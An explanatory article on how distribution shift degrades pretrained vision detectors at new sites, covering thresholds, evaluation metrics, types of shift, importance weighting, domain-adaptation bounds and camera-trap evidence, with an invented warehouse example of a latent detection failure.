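# Distribution shift when a pretrained vision model moves to a new site, and why months of good performance can hide a failure

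## A trained detector at a new site

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. It matters in computer vision because most organisations take a model that somebody else trained on images from other places and install it at a site with its own building, cameras, recording equipment and passing scenes. Such a model can lose accuracy on its first day. It can also work well for months and then fail when conditions appear that were rare in its training images, such as fast motion or a new video format. The later failure is harder to foresee because months of good performance look like evidence that the model will keep working.

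The models discussed here are detectors, which mark where specified kinds of objects appear in an image and give each mark a confidence score.

### From a frame to an alarm

A detector takes one frame of video and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The raw list is too long to use because one image can yield thousands of boxes, many of them overlapping (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). A step called non-maximum suppression removes the overlapping duplicates. The software then discards every box whose score falls below a fixed decision threshold, and the rest of the system receives only the boxes that remain.

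An alarm system must also turn the detector's boxes into a yes or a no. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, examined this step with two publicly available detectors. The standard rule raises an alarm if any box in the image reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses, where a miss is an object that is present but not reported. Lowering it does the reverse, but only up to a point. Some of the fire and smoke images in the test scored 0.00 because the model produced no box for them, even with the cut-off at 0.001, so no threshold can recover them.

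Confidence scores are often not accurate probabilities. Of the boxes a detector scores at 0.8, the share that are correct may not be 80%, and it can differ between models. When Sandireddy ran both detectors on the same 4,306 test images with a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. With a threshold of 0.25, they missed 4.3% and 2.3%. A threshold chosen for one model and one kind of image therefore can't be assumed to work for others.

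### How evaluators score a detector

To decide whether a box is right, evaluators compare it with a box that a person drew around the object. The usual measure is the overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the two boxes share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 25 pixels to one side, the two share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is 50 pixels to the side, the IoU drops to one third. Evaluators commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5, so they would count the first box as a correct detection and the second as two errors, a false detection and a missed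 person.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all reported boxes}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{objects found}}{\text{all objects present}}$$

Precision and recall figures apply only to the threshold at which they were measured. In *CAppleNet* (2026), a study of a detector that locates the stem cavity and calyx of apples, raising the threshold to 0.60 increased precision to 0.96 but lowered recall to 0.80. At 0.70, recall fell to 0.69. *CAppleNet* uses a threshold of 0.15 because, for its purpose, missing a landmark is worse than occasionally detecting a false one.

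Average precision does not depend on a single confidence threshold. The evaluator moves the threshold through its whole range, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes. In mAP@0.5, a predicted box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

Published comparisons rely heavily on mAP, which suits that purpose, but *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that whoever deploys a detector has to pick one fixed threshold. Two models with similar mAP can perform quite differently at that threshold. Sandireddy's two detectors had mAPs of 0.746 and 0.771, and both gave a randomly chosen fire or smoke image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time. But at a threshold of 0.5, one missed twice as many fire or smoke images as the other because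 its scores were generally lower.

### Checkpoints and how sites reuse them

A checkpoint is a file of model weights saved from training. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the same model. Many detectors start from a checkpoint trained on COCO, a general-purpose image dataset with 80 everyday object categories, and developers then train them further for a particular job.

A new site can run the checkpoint unchanged, with the threshold that came with it. This takes no extra work but can go badly. In *WasteBench*, Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one collection of waste images and tested them on others, which came from sorting-plant conveyors, streets, drones and rivers. On average, a detector kept between 18% and 48% of the mAP it had reached on the collection it was trained on. Detectors did only slightly better when moved from one plant's conveyor to another's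 than when moved to a different type of scene. Some of the loss is an artefact, because annotators labelled different objects in different collections, and a correct box on an unlabelled item counts as an error. The remaining loss is still large enough for a buyer to notice.

The organisation can also keep the weights and set a new threshold on local images. Sandireddy did this by sorting n local images that contain the object from lowest to highest score and setting the threshold at the score in position α(n+1), rounded down, where α is the acceptable share of misses. With 199 images and a target of 5%, that is the tenth-lowest score. The 5% target gave typical thresholds of 0.277 for one fire detector and 0.420 for the other. Lowering the target to 1% led to false alarms on 6.7% to 21.9% of clean images, depending on the detector and the alarm rule. The images used to choose a threshold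 should also be separate from those used to evaluate it. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), on detectors of polyps in the colon, warns that a threshold fitted to the evaluated images makes the result look better than it is, and *CAppleNet* chose its threshold of 0.15 that way.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights by training the checkpoint on labelled data from the new site. In the waste benchmark, Bekhouche and colleagues found that 100 labelled local images brought a detector back to between 77% and 93% of its home accuracy. They used more than 100 labelled images in total, since they also used the full local validation set to pick the best checkpoint. Earlier training helps even when the move is only between cameras in the same room. In *Toward Scalable Co-located Practical Learning* (2026), a detector trained on one camera and then adapted to another in the same room reached an mAP@0.5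 of 0.848, against 0.815 for one trained on the new view alone.

Fine-tuning can weaken a detector outside the new task. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) measured the share of objects that still received a well-placed box when their kind was absent from the fine-tuning data. That share fell by 1.3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the detector and the data. A site that fine-tunes on a few quiet weeks of footage may therefore lose some of the original checkpoint's ability, and its own test images will not show the loss.

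### What a test score promises

A test score is an average over test images. It predicts the average over new images if they come from the same source in the same proportions, an assumption that *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) traces to classical machine-learning theory. The score is no guarantee of performance on images from elsewhere. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same.

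Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Amazon in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*. They trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images of the forks in a goods lift, so that software could measure the spacing of the tines and flag damaged forks. On another 1,467 laboratory images, the detectors scored 94.9%, 95.3% and 96.1% mAP, and the team expected them to perform about equally. The systems built on these detectors correctly judged 63%, 3% and 93% of 1,089 images from a working warehouse.

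The laboratory figures could not have been used to predict how the three models would rank at the new site. Liu and colleagues attribute the best model's result to its backbone, the part of a vision model that turns pixels into features. That is plausible, but the three models differ in too many respects to confirm it. The reported figures also cover only false alarms. For each model, the accuracy and the false-alarm rate add up to 100%, as they would if every image showed a sound fork, so the experiment does not show how many damaged forks the models would miss.

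The same restriction applies to thresholds as to scores. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, point out that a statistical guarantee attached to a threshold holds only for data with a similar mix of distances, weather and locations to the data used to select it. Outside that mix, detectors often fail by missing objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a detector trained on one set of driving images and tested on another, whose errors at its chosen threshold were mostly missed objects. This is only one detector on one pair of datasets, but in an alarm system misses are more worrying than false alarms because they produce no alert for anyone to check.

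### An invented warehouse

In this invented example, a company trains a person detector on footage from several warehouses and sells the checkpoint. Another warehouse uses it unchanged, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, to monitor an aisle where forklifts cross a walkway. The detector reads frames from the site's video recorder, and when it detects a person, a signal stops the forklifts. It works for six months. Staff walk through the aisle thousands of times, and nobody records a failure.

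In the seventh month, a worker runs across the aisle. The detector gives the boxes around the runner scores of about 0.2, so the software discards them and sends no signal. Later that month, a contractor replaces the recorder with a newer model that compresses video differently. The aisle, cameras and staff have not changed, but people who are walking now get scores near the threshold, and the software fails to report some of them.

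Both events are plausible. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) tested a fine-tuned person detector in simulated scenes where only the people's poses changed. The detector found people in unusual poses less well than people standing upright, and their smaller height in the image alone did not explain the difference. Swapping one set of digital human figures for another, with everyone still standing, changed recall by about 17 percentage points.

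### Latent failure

A latent failure is a weakness in an installed system that stays hidden until a particular condition triggers it. The warehouse detector was as bad at detecting runners on its first day as in its seventh month, because its weights and threshold had not changed.

A little arithmetic shows how a weakness of this sort hides. Let $w_c$ be the share of frames with a person in them that fall under condition $c$, and $m_c$ the share of those frames in which the detector misses the person. Then

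$$\text{overall miss rate}=\sum_c w_c\,m_c$$

Suppose the detector misses a walking person in 2% of frames and a running person in 90%. Missing a walker does little harm because the detector usually finds the person in the next frame. If one frame in a thousand shows a runner, the overall miss rate is 2.09%, compared with 2.00% without runners, and no manager would notice the difference. If nobody runs during the evaluation window, the period and footage on which the site judges the detector, the measured rate is 2.00% however badly the detector handles runners.

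An immediate drop on transfer is easier to notice because the miss rate is high in ordinary conditions, which make up most of the footage. A few days of checking will expose it. The losses in the waste benchmark were of this kind.

Accuracy can also decline gradually as the scenes or the population change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* uses the phrase "AI aging" and cautions that the decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. The remedy in *dashi* (2026), a software library for describing shifts in data, is to schedule retraining and set alarms on the trend. But these alarms only help when there is a trend to detect. The warehouse's record was flat before the worker ran, so a chart of it would have looked reassuring. The change at the recorder was also sudden, with the share of frames in the new encoding going from zero to all of them in an afternoon.

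### Latent faults and triggering conditions

Car makers have had to name similar things, and two standards cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and its first part defines the vocabulary (ISO, 2018). Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard's chain of causes in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. It may show up as an error, which is a wrong value somewhere in the system, and the error may lead to a failure, in which the component stops doing its job.

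*Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines a latent fault as a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and no driver perceives within a set interval. A multiple-point fault causes harm only in combination with another, independent fault. A typical example is a monitoring circuit that has failed unnoticed, which causes no harm until the part it monitors also fails.

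Every part of the warehouse detector works as designed, but the system still misses the runner. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases in road vehicles, where a hazard arises even though the system is free of the faults covered by ISO 26262. The cause is a functional insufficiency, such as poor robustness to variations in sensor input, and the standard identifies machine learning as an area where this matters. The specific condition in a scenario that sets off the hazard is called the triggering condition. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

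Like a latent fault, a detector's latent failure is hidden, but it needs only a triggering condition, not a second fault, to do harm. The runner fits ISO 21448, but the recorder is harder to classify. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software anomalies under ISO 26262 and environmental interference under ISO 21448, so a bug that made the recorder corrupt frames would count as a fault. The recorder in the invented example works as its manual describes, but its compression is unfamiliar to the detector, which makes it a variation in input. A technician who tested each device in turn would find nothing to repair.

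ISO 26262 also has a rule for arguing from a good service record, called the "proven in use" argument. ISO allows a product to be a candidate for this argument only if its design and conditions of use are identical or very nearly identical to those of a product already in operation. By that standard, the warehouse's six months would count for a detector that watches walking staff through the old recorder.

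## Covariate shift: what it means and what can be guaranteed

The "proven in use" rule requires conditions that are identical or almost identical. When conditions differ more than that, statisticians can sometimes still recalculate the error rate for a new site without labelling any new images, provided they know how its mix of conditions differs from the old site's. This works for only some kinds of change, so the kinds need exact definitions.

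### Kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ the right answer for it, which in the warehouse is whether the frame shows a person. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the frequency of each pair of image and answer at a particular place. It splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each image occurs, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each answer given the image. Researchers call the distribution behind the training and test images the source, $S$, and the distribution at the new site the target, $T$. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, define covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$ alone:

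$$p_S(x)\neq p_T(x),\qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x)$$

In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, but the appearance of each class, $p(x\mid y)$, does not. For example, a warehouse might have twice as many people on foot as before, but they dress and move the same way. In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same image gets a different label. This happens if one site counts a driver seated in a forklift as a person and another does not.

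Label shift and covariate shift can occur together. If every image is unambiguous, having more pedestrians changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$, so both definitions apply. When some images are ambiguous, label shift can occur without covariate shift. Suppose a certain dark shape appears equally often in frames with a person and in frames without one. If half of all frames contain a person at the old site and one in 20 does at the new site, the probability that a frame with that shape contains a person falls from 50% to 5%. So $p(y\mid x)$ has changed, even though people look the same as before.

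Describing the effect of a new camera or recorder requires one more variable. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) write $z$ for the physical reality in front of the scanner and treat the image $x$ as an imperfect measurement of it. Acquisition shift is a change in $p(x\mid z)$, so the same scene produces a different image. In their example, a team trains a model on brain scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, and a clinic then uses it on younger patients with a conventional 1.5-tesla machine. The change of scanner causes an acquisition shift, and the difference in age causes a population shift. They list five types of shift in all, which correspond roughly to terms from general machine learning.

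| Name in medical imaging | What changes | Rough equivalent | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | $p(z)$ | Covariate shift | More people run |
| Annotation shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | Concept shift | Seated drivers now count as people |
| Prevalence shift | $p(y)$ | Label shift | More frames contain a person |
| Manifestation shift | $p(z\mid y)$ | Conditional shift | Staff in a cold store wear hooded suits |
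| Acquisition shift | $p(x\mid z)$ | Domain shift | A new recorder compresses the video differently |

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) classify shifts differently, counting differences between scanners as covariate shift. This classification is safe only while the new image still determines the answer. By Bayes' rule, what an image implies about the scene depends on $p(x\mid z)$, so a change in how images are recorded can also alter $p(y\mid x)$.

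It is also hard to tell the types of shift apart using only a model's outputs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* points out that a change in image characteristics can move the outputs much as a change in disease prevalence does. The two need different remedies, because recalibrating the outputs for a new prevalence assumes that nothing else has shifted. Similarly, if a warehouse manager sees fewer person alarms, fewer people may be walking through the aisle, or the new encoding may be pushing their detection scores below the threshold.

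### Three changes at the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse hires couriers who run. Frames with runners become more common, but a frame that shows a runner still shows a person. Only $p(x)$ has changed, so this is covariate shift.

The new recorder changes the pixels of every frame. A person comparing the old and new versions of a frame would draw the same box on both, so $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged and this acquisition shift is also a covariate shift. It is more severe than the shift the couriers cause, because runners were rare in the source, while the new encoding may never have occurred there.

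Suppose a worker runs past a camera with a long exposure and appears in the frame only as a grey smear, identical to the one a passing forklift leaves. The probability that a smear is a person depends on the traffic. It might be 5% at the source, where few people ran, and 40% at the warehouse. Because $p(y\mid x)$ has changed, this is not covariate shift. No detector given only this frame can do well, because it must treat indistinguishable smears alike. At the warehouse, a detector that always reports a person is wrong on 60% of the smears, and one that never does is wrong on 40% and misses every runner. Training on more smears would teach a model only the local proportions. Telling people from forklifts requires more light, a shorter exposure or a neighbouring frame in which the person is visible.

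The smear also shows that $y$ is ambiguous, since it could mean the box an annotator draws or whether a worker was in the aisle. Castro and colleagues ask whether digitally editing an image would change its label. It would change a box drawn by eye, but not whether a worker was there. The two labels agree on sharp frames. When the smear hides a worker, the annotator draws no box, so an evaluator marks the detector correct for reporting nothing, even though the forklift doesn't stop for the worker.

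### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, an evaluator can calculate the target error exactly from the source distribution. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output $f(x)$ is. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its average is the error rate. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_T[\ell]&=\sum_{x,y}\ell(f(x),y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)\\&=\sum_{x,y}\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_S(x)\\&=\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell\right]\end{aligned}$$

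The second line multiplies and divides by $p_S(x)$. The third assumes covariate shift, because it uses the source's $p(y\mid x)$ for the target. The ratio $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is the importance weight, so an image 20 times as common at the target as at the source gets a weight of 20. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) used such weights to correct the fitting of regression models.

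Some invented figures show how it works. Fast motion appears in 1% of source frames, and the detector gets 40% of those wrong. It gets 2% of the other frames wrong. At a new site, 20% of frames show fast motion. The two error rates are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{source:}\quad&0.01\times0.40+0.99\times0.02\approx2.4\%\\\text{target:}\quad&0.20\times0.40+0.80\times0.02=9.6\%\end{aligned}$$

The weight is 0.20/0.01 = 20 for a fast frame and 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, for any other. An evaluator with 1,000 labelled source frames would expect about 10 fast frames with 4 errors and 990 others with about 20 errors. After weighting, the fast frames contribute 80 errors and the others about 16, for a total of 96 in 1,000, or 9.6%. The evaluator needs to know what share of the new site's frames show fast motion, but doesn't need any labels from that site.

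The price is precision, since ten frames now carry a fifth of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{1000^2}{10\times20^2+990\times0.81^2}\approx215$$

So the 1,000 source frames are worth about 215 equally weighted ones. The figure gets worse as the site moves further from the source.

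| Fast frames at the site | Error rate at the site | Weight of a fast source frame | Effective size of 1,000 source frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 3.9% | 5 | 861 |
| 20% | 9.6% | 20 | 215 |
| 50% | 21.0% | 50 | 40 |

Even 215 is too high, because the formula uses only the weights and the errors here are concentrated in the heavily weighted frames. If the detector gets three of the ten fast frames wrong instead of four, the estimate drops from 9.6% to 7.6%. The estimate's standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, roughly what 90 randomly chosen labelled frames from the new site would give, so an organisation that can label 100 local frames is better off doing that.

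In the example, somebody had already sorted the frames into fast and slow. Without such categories, the evaluator has to estimate the ratio for whole images. One method is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both and gives an image a 95% probability of coming from the target, the weight is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, explain why this works poorly with high-dimensional inputs. The ratio has to account for every difference between the two sites, including those irrelevant to the answer. If the new warehouse has a green floor, the classifier can tell the sites apart by floor color, and the weights then reflect that color instead of motion.

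### Conditions that the source never contained

Without the ten fast frames in the source, the weight for fast motion would be 0.20/0, which is undefined. Importance weighting requires $p_S(x)>0$ wherever $p_T(x)>0$. That is, the support of the target (the set of inputs it can produce) must lie inside the support of the source.

A better method cannot remove this limit. Imagine two detectors that behave identically on slow frames, with errors on 2% of them, but one gets every fast frame right and the other gets every fast frame wrong. They score the same on a source without fast frames, but at the new site, where 20% of frames are fast, their error rates are 1.6% and 21.6%. Source data alone cannot narrow that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the equivalent argument for training. Two target problems can be identical on everything in the source but differ on the inputs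 it lacks, so no method that learns only from the source can guarantee low error on both. Castro and colleagues likewise say that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

Such gaps may come from the way people select images. Castro and colleagues list image quality control, such as removing noisy or low-contrast scans, as a selection process that makes training data differ from the population. A team that deletes blurred frames before annotation similarly removes fast motion from its data. A condition can also be within the support but absent from the test images. If one source frame in 10,000 is fast, the weight on fast frames for the site is well defined, at 2,000, but a random test set of 1,000 frames has about a 90% chance of containing none.

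Support also depends on how one describes an image. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so overlap between sites is meaningful only for categories such as "fast" or for the features that a backbone computes. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) count an input as shared only if both distributions give it more than a minimum density, because many textbook distributions overlap everywhere in theory. Under this rule, the re-encoded video might lie inside the source's support for one backbone and outside it for another.

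### The Ben-David bound

Another line of theory does without weights and sets a ceiling on the target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known result. It concerns classifiers that give a yes or a no, and it does not assume that the right answers are the same in both places. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

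$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the error rates at the target and the source, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the classifiers that training could have produced. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the two sets of images are for this class:

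$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

The divergence is based on the pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ whose rate of disagreement differs most between source and target images. The hat marks an estimate from $m'$ unlabelled images from each place, and the square-root term allows for sampling error in that estimate. This term grows with $d$, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both places.

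To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. The error rate of $h$ at the target is at most the error rate of $h^*$ there plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate at the target is at most their disagreement rate at the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate at the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities and adding the allowance for sampling gives the bound.

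In the fast-motion example, the bound holds but is loose. Suppose the two sites differ only in their share of fast frames, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains two classifiers that disagree on all fast frames and no others. They disagree on 1% of source images and 20% of target images, so half the divergence is 19 percentage points. Even without its other two terms, the bound is 2.4% + 19% = 21.4%, while the true error is 9.6%. If the new site also differs in having a green floor, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains two classifiers that disagree on every image with a green floor and no others, half the divergence is 100 points. The bound is then at least 102.4%, so it guarantees nothing about the error.

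The sampling term can be worse still. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with Amazon product reviews. Their linear classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and they used between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the square-root term comes to about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.05 would take more than 400 million reviews. Ben-David and colleagues left the term out of their approximation and did not present the result of that approximation as a numerical estimate of the error. For neural networks, the VC dimension can grow faster than the number of weights, and detectors have millions of weights.

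The other terms are also hard to estimate. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of them wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. They approximated the divergence by training a linear classifier to distinguish source data from target data. This gives a lower bound on the divergence, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. The approximation was still useful for comparing sources, since training on product types that it placed farther from the target led to higher errors. A buyer could likewise use it to choose between two checkpoints, but not to guarantee the performance of either.

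Later bounds have improved on this, but not by enough for certification. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. They computed four bounds on two image tasks built to satisfy both covariate shift and overlap, one using handwritten digits and the other using chest X-rays (about 246,000 source images and 90,000 target images). All four bounds exceeded 100%.

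When Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to tighten the error bounds, some fell below 100%. The tightest bound required target labels. The tightest bound that an evaluator could compute without those labels used importance weights, which Breitholtz and Johansson assumed were known perfectly. That bound also applies to the average error over a family of randomly perturbed networks, whereas a site installs one particular checkpoint.

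Mishra and Liu try to bound the error of one given classifier. Their method, a refinement of earlier work by Rosenfeld and Garg, trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source images and disagree with it as much as possible on target images. The critic's disagreement then serves as an estimate of the worst case, on the assumption that the true answers are no more hostile to the classifier than the critic is. They tested it mainly on image-classification datasets. In the version that works from the classifier's final outputs, the predicted minimum accuracy held in 93% of cases and was off by 12 percentage points on average. The version that works from its internal features held in 99% of cases but was off by 25 points. A simpler method based on confidence scores was off by only 7 points, but its predictions held in just 29% of cases. (These figures leave out models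 trained to make source and target features look alike, for which the 93% dropped to 73%.)

All these methods assume that the unlabelled target images are a representative sample of the target distribution. If the warehouse supplies six months of footage in which nobody runs, the resulting bound does not cover performance when someone does.

### How far the assumption holds

Exact covariate shift is probably rare. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites empirical work in which real datasets often violated the assumption. A site cannot check it with unlabelled images, because it concerns the relation between images and labels. Breitholtz and Johansson call it a strong assumption for this reason. Annotation differences like those in the waste benchmark are enough to violate it.

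Broad categories cause a less obvious problem. The worked example assumed that the detector gets 40% of fast frames wrong at both sites. But the source's fast frames might show people jogging in daylight, and the warehouse's might show people sprinting under dim lamps. If the detector gets 70% of the warehouse's fast frames wrong, the overall error rate there is 15.6%, not 9.6%. The calculation is then wrong even if the definition of covariate shift holds for individual images, because "fast" covers different images at the two sites.

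### Weights in the training of deep networks

Developers also use importance weights in training, multiplying each image's loss by its weight so that errors on heavily weighted images count more. With deep networks this often achieves little. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but it had almost disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Taking a majority vote over nine runs at each weighting raised the 82% figure, but the weights still mattered no more than the random starting point.

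The likely reason is that these networks are flexible enough to classify every training image correctly, which leaves no errors for the importance weights to shift from some images to others. In a simpler model that must make some errors, the weights determine where. Theorists had already shown that when a straight boundary can separate the data, ordinary training of a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the points lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of why the weights' effect fades. Byrd and Lipton could restore some of that effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, but the strength of the penalty then determined how much the importance weights counted.

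Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, which is the remedy for label shift, so their evidence on covariate shift is indirect. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, saw the same fading and then tried a direct test, merging cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle" and varying the proportions within each group between training and testing. Weighting made almost no difference, but every model scored about 50.3% on a two-way choice, little better than guessing, so the test can't show whether weighting helps. *Contextures* (2025) reports a stronger negative result from a large empirical study, in which reweighting was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. That study attributed earlier successes to researchers not tuning the ordinary training properly.

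The most relevant results for pretrained models come from Jiao and colleagues, who learned compact features, estimated the importance weights from them and trained a weighted classifier on photographs from four sources. When the networks started from random values, the method beat ordinary training on all four targets, including by 76.6% to 59.2% on Amazon product photographs. When they started from pretrained weights, it did worse on three of the four, scoring 85.9% against 95.8% on the same Amazon images. The study compared whole training pipelines, so the importance weights may not explain the whole loss. Still, these results give a site with a pretrained detector no reason to expect weighting to help.

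Weighting does help in some settings. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that learn from pairs of unlabelled image sets with different class proportions, and its method did better with importance weights than without them. In one test, the training data included kinds of digit images that did not occur at the target, and the method correctly gave them low weights. This case is easier than the reverse, because weights can reduce the influence of extra source images but cannot supply missing ones, such as images of runners when the source has none.

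Gogolashvili and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the findings. They proved that kernel ridge regression, a family of models, needs weighting when the model class cannot represent the true relation between inputs and answers. The model must then fit some inputs less accurately than others, and the weights favour accuracy on the inputs that are common at the target. If the class can represent the true relation, training without weights approaches the same solution given enough data. Very flexible networks are close to this second case, which would explain why weights change them so little.

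These doubts concern training. A site that receives a finished checkpoint can still use weights to estimate its target error, because the formula for that error holds for any fixed detector, however flexible the network. The difficulty is finding enough labelled frames of fast motion, or of the new video format, to apply the weights to.

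## How much accuracy varies between sites and over time

Few sites have enough labelled frames to measure their own error rate, but wildlife researchers have labelled images from hundreds of sites. They use camera traps, fixed cameras that take a short burst of pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera watches one scene for months or years, people later name the animals, and many projects run the same model on all their cameras. The records show how much a model's accuracy varies between sites and over time at a single site. Much of this research concerns classifiers, which name the animal in an image, so some of it applies to detectors only by analogy.

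### Familiar cameras and new ones

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran an early controlled test with 57,868 images from 20 randomly chosen cameras in the American Southwest. Ten cameras supplied training images from even-numbered days and test images from odd-numbered days. Nine others supplied a second test set, and the researchers used images from the last to help decide when to stop training. All 20 cameras were in one region with the same species, so they differed mainly in their view.

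| Task | Measure | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal from the whole image | Error rate | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Naming the animal from a crop around it | Error rate | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Locating the animal in each frame | mAP@0.5 | 77.1% | 70.2% |
| Locating it in the most confident frame of a burst | mAP@0.5 | 84.8% | 84.1% |

Classification errors more than doubled at new cameras. The detector, which started from a COCO checkpoint, lost much less accuracy, and almost none when it could find the animal in any of several frames from a burst. A high mAP can still hide poor precision at high recall. Finding 95% of the animals meant accepting so many boxes that only about 1% were correct. In the missed detections that Beery and colleagues show from new cameras, the best box scored below 0.2, so a typical threshold would have discarded it.

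Adding more training images from the same places improved accuracy at new cameras only slightly. The crop-based classifier correctly classified 80.6% of animals there when trained on a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a larger version of this comparison called iWildCam. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives its size as 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, with 8,154 test images from the same cameras and 42,791 from 48 others. The score is macro-F1, the average over all species of

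$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Models with standard training scored 47.0 out of 100 at the cameras they were trained on and 31.0 at new ones, even though the training data came from hundreds of cameras.

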